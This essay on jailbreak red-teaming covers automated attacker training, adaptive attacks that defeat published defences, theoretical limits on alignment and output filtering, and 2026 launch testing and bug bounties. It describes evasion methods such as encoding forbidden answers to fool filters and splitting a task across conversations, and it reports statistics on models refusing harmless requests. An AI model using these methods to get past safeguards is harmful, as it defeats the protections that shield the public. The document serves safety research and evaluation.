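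The target was the same in every row, so the rise from nine categories to 13 came entirely from a better attacker. A developer who had stopped after the untrained attacker might have thought the model fairly safe in the remaining five categories. Hu and colleagues found that an attacker trained only on successes in the nine weak categories could also break four of the other five. Nothing in the original results indicated that the training would carry over to those categories.

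Improving one measure can also worsen another. Training the attacker only for success led it to cover the most categories but reduced the number of topics, because it relied more on what already worked. The attacker trained on all three goals beat the untrained one on every measure, but succeeded less often than the one trained only for success.

Hu and colleagues use "coverage" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of categories in which attacks often succeed. A perfectly safe model would therefore score 0% however thoroughly they had tested it. Because of the 10% threshold, a category in which 1,800 of the 20,000 prompts worked would count as uncovered, though an attacker needs only one of them. Diversity counts topics rather than techniques, so attacks on 300 topics might all use the same trick. Fidelity is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will get harmful answers, but less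 useful for jailbreaks, because attackers may write prompts that no ordinary user would.

Training the target to refuse successful prompts had a limited effect here as well. The researchers did this twice, retraining the attacker each time, and the attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% and then to 39.4%.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In both retraining experiments, the attacker could adapt to the repair, but the defence could not adapt in turn. Attackers have the same advantage after a release. They can study the safeguards for as long as they like, while the developer has to choose its test prompts beforehand.

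Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. For the retest, the researchers used several automated methods and an online competition with more than 500 participants, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the grader.

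| Type of defence | Defences retested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not meant to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

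On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against AI agents, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, while the other ten defences deal with prompt injection. The direct evidence about jailbreaks therefore comes from these two, which adaptive attacks defeated 98% and 100% of the time on HarmBench requests. The researchers warn that their figures do not rank the defences, because the tests differed. They deliberately gave the attackers a large computing budget to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. The results do not show how a commercial product with several layers of safeguards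 would hold up.

The study gives strong evidence for a narrower claim, that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will resist attacks designed for it. A new automated test does not fully solve the problem either. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people with different ideas had an obvious advantage over a single search method, but a real product also faces that many people. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers keep using human testers and tell them exactly how the safeguards work.

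### Why a harmful behaviour may always be reachable

The experiments do not show whether a better defence could eventually stop every attack. Several theoretical papers argue that at least certain kinds of defence could not, but each argument depends on assumptions that a real product may not meet.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider the model alone, without classifiers or account controls. They score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and assume the following:

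1. The model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, written P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

2. The weight α of the badly behaved part is greater than zero. Safety training may have made it tiny, but has not removed it.

3. The badly behaved part behaves badly whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.

4. The two parts write differently enough to tell apart. Each sentence typical of the badly behaved part is evidence that this part is producing the text, and on average raises the logarithm of the odds by at least β.

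5. The attacker can make the prompt as long as necessary.

From these assumptions, it follows that some prompt will bring the model's average score to within ε of γ or lower. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

L = (1 / β) × [ln(1 / α) + ln(1 / ε) + ln 4]

A language model continues text in the manner of what it has already read. If we describe the model as a weighted mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts, then by Bayes' rule, each sentence in the badly behaved style increases that part's weight, because that part now better explains the conversation. With enough such sentences, the badly behaved part dominates even if its starting weight was very small.

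In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1 / α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If ln(1 / α) = 20 (α is about two in a billion), β = 5 and ε = 0.1, L is about 4.7 sentences. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, L would rise only to about 6.1. Generating sixteen answers and keeping the best, a safeguard that did well in Anthropic's early crowdworker study, would add about half a sentence to L. A developer's opening instructions to the model help more, because the length that guarantees success grows in proportion to their length.

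Wolf and colleagues note that a better-aligned model requires a longer prompt to jailbreak, so a limit on prompt length could in theory protect it. This offers little reassurance, because a thousandfold improvement adds only a sentence or two to the required prompt. A prompt of length L is also sufficient under the theorem's assumptions, but shorter prompts might work too. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would lower α and raise β.

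The weakest assumption is that the model is a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts. Nobody can extract the badly behaved part from a real model, so the researchers trained a separate model to stand in for it. Prompts from this stand-in changed Llama 2 13B's behaviour after roughly the predicted three sentences. But the researchers tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving accurate instructions for a weapon. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

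### Why filters cannot catch everything

A developer can accept that the model will sometimes misbehave and put a filter around it. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a filter judging the meaning of a text cannot be perfect either.

Part of the researchers' argument uses Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, which states that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A filter that had to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one would need such a procedure. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

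Another part covers all text and does not need unlimited memory. It assumes that the filter checks only the model's output, that the model can follow instructions to rewrite its answer in a code, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. For example, the library chatbot must not reveal who the murderer is. If it outputs "The garden needs rain", the filter cannot determine whether this is a remark about the garden or an agreed code for the butler. Since any permitted sentence could be a coded version of a forbidden one, a filter that never lets a forbidden meaning through has to block everything.

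This proof does not cover filters that check the prompt and answer together, such as the later classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues. Such a filter can detect a request to encode the answer and refuse it. Glukhov and colleagues reply that judging what a complicated set of instructions will do leads back to the problem with programs. A developer could avoid this by blocking all encoded text, but would then refuse some honest programmers and puzzle-solvers. The argument also depends on the model encoding its answers accurately. If it makes mistakes, the answers will be garbled, though access to a tool that runs computer code could fix this.

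An attacker may not need a code. Glukhov and colleagues describe users who divide a forbidden task into harmless pieces, request each in a separate conversation and combine the results. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect this. The method works only if the attacker knows how the pieces fit together or can get the model to explain it, which an expert is more likely to manage than the novice whom developers worry about most. Allowing only answers from an approved list could prevent the attack, but it would make the system little more useful than a page of frequently asked questions.

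*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that filters are limited by what they can compute, as well as by what they can know. If a filter is separate from the model and has only "black-box" access to it, meaning that it cannot look inside, filtering either prompts or outputs can require solving computational problems that no practical filter could solve. The paper concludes that developers cannot leave all safety judgments to an outside filter.

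An outside filter could still stop most attacks despite that conclusion, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case can be easy in the cases that usually arise. The final version of Cunningham and colleagues' system also reads the model's internal activity, so the argument, which assumes black-box access, does not apply to it. Only testing can show how well that system works.

### Making attacks expensive

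None of these results rules out a defence that makes attacks slow and costly. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, a field where engineers have long protected systems they cannot prove safe. They suggest controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks, even though a determined attacker can get past them.

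To measure this kind of protection, *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost of a successful jailbreak as

cost = average effort per request / attack success rate

Evaluators can measure the effort per successful jailbreak in queries or any other unit. Dividing the effort with the defence by the effort without it gives an index of how much the defence helps. Suppose attackers make an average of 10 queries per request against an unprotected model and succeed with half of the requests. Each success then takes 20 queries on average. With a defence in place, they make an average of 90 queries per request and succeed with 5% of the requests, so each success takes 1,800. Attackers can still jailbreak the model, but they need 90 times as many queries per success.

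The index is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have scored very well against old, fixed attacks. A better attack can suddenly cut the cost of breaking a defence, even if the defence hasn't changed.

Nasr and colleagues also set a strict standard for security. They argue that if an attacker can break a defence by running a cluster of ordinary graphics processors for 24 hours, it is not secure in the way good encryption is, because breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has. That standard is reasonable against a government or a well-funded criminal group. A weaker defence may still stop a novice who would give up after an afternoon, unless somebody has already published a working jailbreak.

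## Repairing, retesting and releasing: what three launches in 2026 showed

Once testers report a jailbreak, the developer has to stop it working without blocking too many honest requests. OpenAI describes its routine as reproducing the attack, mitigating it and testing again. The 2026 launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave outsiders a partial view of how this works under pressure.

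### From a reported jailbreak to a repair

Engineers start by reproducing the attack. They need the whole conversation, the model version and its settings, and often many attempts. An attack that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average has about a two-in-three chance of failing 20 times in a row. Engineers who try it only 20 times may therefore think the tester made a mistake or, when retesting after the repair, wrongly think they have fixed the problem.

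They then decide how much to block. Suppose a reader gets the library chatbot to reveal a murderer's name by asking for it spelled backwards. The engineers could block requests for murderers' names in reverse, which is quick and affects almost nobody else, but the next reader might ask for the name in a simple cipher. Blocking every request to disguise text would stop both readers, but would also stop a teacher who is setting a word puzzle.

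The retest should match what the developer wants to claim. Replaying the recorded attack shows whether the engineers blocked it. Testing variants they have not seen shows whether the repair covers the whole class of attack. Neither test replaces a new search against the repaired system. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, the repaired model resisted nearly all the held-back prompts from the old search, but a new search still found successful attacks.

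Engineers also need to measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks. Suppose a coding assistant handles ten million requests a day, of which 100 use a known jailbreak. A new classifier blocks 99 of the 100, but it also blocks an extra 0.1% of the harmless requests. That is about 10,000 more harmless requests blocked each day, or about 100 for each attack stopped.

OpenAI publishes scores for both kinds of error in its models' own refusals of biology requests, measured without the outer safeguards. The table shows these scores as error rates.

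| Model | Unsafe answers to severe-risk requests | Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four on dangerous requests, but it refused almost a third of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost no harmless requests and was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 in all three columns, so a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests. But if a developer published only the first column, a repair that also made its model refuse many harmless requests could look like an improvement with no drawback.

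Developers can reduce the effect of false alarms by letting a weaker model answer blocked requests. When safeguards block a request to GPT-5.6 Sol, ChatGPT users can retry it on a less capable model. Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An honest user then gets a weaker answer instead of none, and an attacker still can't use the stronger model's skills.

### Why a passed retest may not carry over to the product

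A test result applies to one version of a system, and a single launch can involve several. In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. OpenAI trains these separately for each model because the activity patterns differ. Luna, the smallest model, does not have them, so a successful retest on Sol is weak evidence about Luna. Vetted users in OpenAI's trusted access programmes also get more permissive settings than the public.

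Outside testers often work on a special version of the system. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave them an interface that mirrored the product and added information about the safeguards' decisions. If one setting in such a version is wrong, testers may find a weakness that customers cannot reach or miss one that customers can reach.

Late repairs cause a similar problem, because each one creates a version that nobody has tested. If testers report a jailbreak a week before launch, the developer can delay the release to repair the model and test it again, or release it on time with a repair that outsiders have not checked. Developers also change models after launch. In August 2026, OpenAI issued updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names, so test results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" need a date to show which version was tested.

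Developers publish little about how long testers get. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June, 36 days before OpenAI published the system card for the model's general release on 9 July. Before then, OpenAI had offered a preview while safeguard testing continued. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported "thousands of hours" of testing in the weeks before launch, a total that combines many people's work. Twenty-five testers working 40 hours a week would reach 3,000 hours in three weeks, and three weeks leaves little time for several cycles of attack, repair and retest.

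### GPT-5.5: a repair that outsiders could not confirm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and how well its safeguards prevented misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the results. In one simulation, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. This shows why the safeguards mattered, but it does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

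AISI's researchers built a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from establishing how well the final version worked.

AISI's evidence doesn't show whether the final repair blocked the whole class of attack, only the recorded attack, or neither. In Kaur's terms, a retest that nobody completes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave a developer's beliefs unchanged. OpenAI may have had convincing internal tests, but outsiders had no independent reason to think the problem was fixed. Meanwhile, the model was available in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API.

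The six hours measure how long specialists took. A novice would probably need much longer, unless somebody shared a finished jailbreak.

### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined several rounds of testing by AISI with work by the four private organisations and a large automated search. It gave the outside testers unusually detailed access. GPT-5.6 is protected in part by a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and a second AI model checks whether an answer breaks the rules. Testers could read the second model's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels in real time. AISI also had the exact wording of the policy. Testers who can see why the monitor allowed one message and blocked another can plan their next attempt much more efficiently than an ordinary attacker.

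OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. Public tests of offensive cybersecurity suggested that the jailbroken model kept its skills. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

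These rounds were a demanding retest, because in each new round AISI could attack a system that OpenAI had improved in response to earlier findings. The repairs did not stop new attacks, although they may have made them harder. OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were, what each one found or how long each jailbreak took. AISI's blog lists an evaluation of GPT-5.5 but no separate post on GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the public account of this testing comes from OpenAI.

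The four private organisations also looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced forbidden output on multiple examples, then tried it on longer cybersecurity tasks. It worked with the testers for more than a month and reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. It doesn't say how many there were or whether the testers had time to attack the final version again.

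The automated search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors or their equivalent, the same as running 1,000 of them for 29 days. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of actions. An attack counted as a success only if the model solved the task without any safeguard stopping it.

| Condition | CyberGym success rate |
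|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak after repair | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, whereas some jailbreaks confuse a model so much that it gives poor help. With the original safeguards on, the success rate fell by about 88%, but the attack still succeeded on one task in ten. OpenAI used this result to decide what to strengthen, and the strengthened safeguards stopped the attack completely.

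The 0% shows only that the repair worked against one known attack. OpenAI does not report repeating the whole search on the repaired system before launch, though it planned to continue automated red-teaming after release. The search found a weakness that OpenAI could fix and retest, but AISI's findings show that it did not find every universal jailbreak. These results don't establish that people are generally better than automated search at finding jailbreaks, because AISI's testers had inside information and OpenAI has not published their success rates on CyberGym.

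OpenAI also tested Sol against multi-turn jailbreaks without its outer safeguards, and it resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5. Any large improvement in the whole system's resistance must therefore have come mainly from the safeguards around the model, such as the new classifiers. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but this figure alone is not enough to determine how much harder the system is to jailbreak.

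FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak in any domain when it tried 1,500 fixed attacks on the released GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it cautioned that this was "not a certificate of safety". AISI, however, could study the safeguards and adapt its attacks to them. It also tested pre-launch versions, some of which lacked later repairs, and used long tasks as well as single requests.

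Both results can be correct. AISI's result better indicates what a determined expert might achieve, while FAR.AI's better indicates what someone might achieve by combining tricks from the internet. Neither measures how long an expert with only an ordinary account would take.

### Claude Fable 5: a narrow jailbreak and a suspended model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to keep the public from using these skills. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

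Testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three applies to hours as well as prompts, provided that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. If the total was 3,000 hours, the rate could still be as high as one in every 1,000 hours. If outsiders then spent 30,000 hours on the model after release, the evidence would be consistent with any expected number of discoveries from zero up to 30. As with prompts, the bound holds only if the testers' efforts are independent and resemble those of real attackers. Anthropic thought that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

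The first serious dispute was over a much narrower finding. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

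Few details of the government's reasoning are public. According to Anthropic, the directive cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Commerce Department had imposed the restriction. It also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials were in contact shortly after the discovery.

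Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its first statement said the technique was essentially a request to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. Its later, fuller announcement also covered the exploit code. By then, the company had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

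Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist and chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic's view. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with what the Amazon report contained. Her judgment carries weight because she had read the report, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It cannot by itself show what the technique could expose if someone developed it further. An official worried about Mythos-level skills might reasonably have wanted to know that before leaving the model online, although no public record shows that this was the government's reason. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such skills, but outsiders would need the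 report and access to the model to check.

Part of the dispute came from Anthropic's decision to block many requests that it considered harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories by how dangerous they are, and the low-risk dual-use category overlaps considerably with this margin. A wide margin makes the most harmful help harder to get, but it also means that outsiders can get past a safeguard and report a jailbreak when Anthropic would have preferred to allow the answer. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon finding was such a case. The severity scores Anthropic proposed soon afterwards would help to separate these findings from dangerous ones.

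Anthropic considered the finding minor but repaired the safeguard anyway. It trained a classifier to target the behaviour in the report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may provide information, but too little detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

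Anthropic has not published how many attempts the 99% figure is based on or how much false alarms increased. The figure also covers only the reported technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who tried to get round it. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that the researchers considered both versions extremely strong. That is more outside checking than the public record shows for GPT-5.5's final repair, although here too the public has only the developer's summary of the testers' results.

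On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Testers had still not reported a universal jailbreak by then, so the Amazon finding was consistent with the earlier testing, which had not ruled out narrow jailbreaks. Because the government had acted on a narrow jailbreak, it and Anthropic evidently disagreed about how resistant a model must be before release.

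### The argument for several layers

Anthropic and OpenAI now defend their releases by pointing to layers of safeguards, an argument that does not depend on finding every jailbreak. OpenAI states that no single safeguard is enough against a determined or adaptive attacker, so it combines refusal training with checks during the conversation, account controls and continued testing. Anthropic calls its version "defense in depth". An attacker who gets past one layer should meet another, and monitoring after release should catch some of those who get past them all.

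The argument is strongest when an attack takes many steps. OpenAI says that serious help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. For biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems as they arise, so frequent refusals and account bans would slow the work.

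Whether the cost really rises exponentially depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each. The chance of completing all 50 without a failure is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If the attacker must start over after every failure, finishing takes an average of about 1,930 attempts at individual steps. If the attacker can repeat the failed step, it takes only about 56. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so adding steps is much less of an obstacle.

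Account monitoring can make failures riskier for an attacker. In the same example, suppose the developer suspends the account after 20% of failures. An attacker who repeats failed steps would then finish all 50 without a suspension about one time in three. This protection would be much weaker if the attacker could open another account and continue, so identity checks and detecting linked accounts matter as much as the classifiers. OpenAI monitors signals across an account's activity and can restrict or ban the account, but its system card gives no figures for how quickly this stops an attacker.

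The benefit of layers also depends on whether they miss different attacks. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce the overlap in what they miss.

OpenAI's tests of its monitor suggest that the overlap can be large. The monitor flagged the following shares of high-risk activity in a set of deliberately difficult cases.

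| Domain | From the prompt | From the answer | Overall | Expected if the two checks missed cases independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures and assumes that both checks covered the same cases. For cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the overall rate by less than one percentage point. The prompt check also missed almost every case that the answer check missed. Both checks belong to one monitoring system, so safeguards with less in common may miss fewer of the same cases. The test cases were also harder than ordinary traffic. Still, a developer cannot multiply the layers' separate failure rates to get the failure rate of the whole system.

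### What evidence would refute it

If the argument for layers is right, jailbreaks should take more effort to find as the developer repairs the system. If skilled testers with the same access needed six hours in the first round and still needed six in the tenth, the repairs would be removing individual attacks without making the system much harder to break. OpenAI said that AISI often needed only hours, which is a warning sign, but without the time for each round, readers cannot tell whether jailbreaks became harder to find. Developers could publish those times without revealing how the attacks worked.

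If the argument is right, monitoring will also catch attackers before they can do serious harm. A developer could test this by having a red team use ordinary accounts, without telling the people who review suspicious activity, and measuring how much of a dangerous task the team completes before its accounts are suspended. If teams regularly finished the task, the argument would fail for that task, even if the classifiers had blocked many of their requests. A real attack that succeeded before the developer noticed would be stronger evidence, though one case would not show how often monitoring fails.

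The absence of reported disasters is much weaker evidence for the argument. Good safeguards would produce it, but so would a lack of capable attackers or a failure to detect them. Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable 5 conversations makes detection more likely, but an outsider cannot tell from a month without reported incidents how much misuse the company missed.

AISI's GPT-5.6 findings show that the layers operating during a conversation cannot stop every universal jailbreak, and neither company claims that they can. Both argue that the remaining attacks take enough effort, and that monitoring and account controls act quickly enough, to keep serious misuse unlikely. This is plausible for attackers with little skill or patience. The public evidence is too thin to support much confidence that it holds for well-resourced attackers, because there is little data on how long experts with ordinary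 access need to find a jailbreak and how soon the developer detects them, which are the most relevant measurements.

### What EU and US rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations fall into this category. The requirement took effect in August 2025. It sets no minimum number of testing hours and no maximum attack success rate.

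California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise those assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The Act does not prescribe a red-teaming method.

Anthropic describes its testing with the federal government as a collaboration that it has committed to expand. It has promised designated agencies early access to models and safeguards when a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. It also worked with federal officials as they developed an executive order on advanced AI, issued on 2 June 2026. It proposes a voluntary, industry-wide standard for security and evaluation.

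The directive against Fable 5 used export controls, which let the government cut off access after release without first setting a standard for jailbreak resistance. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical evidence. The company warned that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

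## Why many bug bounties exclude jailbreaks

Once a model is public, far more people can attack it than any red team includes. Software companies have long faced the same problem with ordinary flaws, and many use bug bounties to learn of them before criminals exploit them. Large AI developers also run bug bounties, but most of their public programmes do not pay for jailbreaks.

### How a bounty handles an ordinary flaw

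Suppose a library's website shows each reader's loans at an address that ends in the reader's card number. Someone changes a digit and sees a stranger's loans. The library's bounty covers its website, so the flaw is within the published scope. The finder writes down the steps, and in a stage called triage, a member of staff follows them, sees the stranger's loans and judges how serious the problem is. An engineer then makes the site check who has logged in before it shows the page. The old steps stop working, and the library pays the finder.

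Microsoft's bounty for its AI assistant, Copilot, followed this pattern in late 2024. Microsoft accepted only reports of flaws that it did not already know about and that affected the latest version, and the reports had to include clear steps for reproducing the flaws. It paid for the top two of its four severity levels. A critical flaw earned $30,000 with a high-quality report and $12,000 with a low-quality one. If several people reported the same flaw, the first received the bounty.

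A jailbreak may not count as a security flaw, because security rules usually protect what OpenAI (2025), in its policy on cataloguing flaws, calls the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. For example, if a reader gets a library's chatbot to name the murderer in a detective novel, the chatbot has leaked nobody's records and is still running normally.

Jailbreak reports are harder to triage because the chatbot may refuse when staff try the same prompt. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of the company's first year of paying for reports of AI flaws, explains that when reviewers cannot reproduce a report, they do not know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs once in a hundred tries. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour at least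 once. Even a clear video was sometimes not enough, because closely related models respond differently and later tuning can make a problem disappear and return.

There is also no missing login check for an engineer to add. The library can easily block the reader's exact prompt, but someone else may get the murderer's name with different wording. The library must then decide whether that person has found a new flaw and should be paid for it.

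### From the 2023 exclusion to the Safety Bug Bounty

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it offered between $200 and $20,000 per flaw. TechTarget reported that the program excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. An early version of the rules listed jailbreaks among the exclusions, along with getting the model to write malicious code or pretend to run programs. OpenAI sent people who found such problems to a separate feedback form, which paid nothing.

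In October of that year, Google (2023) published similar rules that distinguished attacks by whom they affected. The rules covered a hidden prompt injection that changed someone else's account, but not a jailbreak that produced forbidden content in the attacker's own session.

Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year and paid more than $50,000 for them. About one report in six led a product team to mitigate the problem, close to the rate across all of Google's bounties. These figures provide little evidence of how a bounty for jailbreaks would fare, since Google did not offer to pay for them. Researchers repeatedly asked it to, and Google said that it would keep the scope under review and fund some researchers to study jailbreaks.

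Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues but includes attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data. Google now appears to judge an attack by its effect, so a prompt injection that deletes the events in a victim's calendar should qualify, while one that only makes a chatbot say something odd earns no reward.

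OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March. It covers problems that could cause harm but don't meet the definition of a security flaw. Researchers can earn money for showing that planted text hijacks another user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. They can also report ways to extract proprietary information about the model's reasoning, or to evade account bans. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI pays for some through private programmes on particular harms, such as biological weapons.

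A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold helps reviewers deal with random output, but they need enough tries to apply it fairly. If reviewers tried each attack ten times and accepted those that succeeded at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail about 38% of the time, and one with a rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time. The threshold also excludes attacks that are unreliable but still dangerous. A planted instruction that works on one agent in ten would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read it.

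OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Some jailbreaks might qualify, but outside researchers can rarely tell how OpenAI would fix one, so they can't count on being paid.

### What the companies accept

In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its original security bounty. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). An exceptional finding can now earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to about $172,000. In an example from OpenAI, reported in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with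 one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. Neither report mentions a change to the exclusion of jailbreaks.

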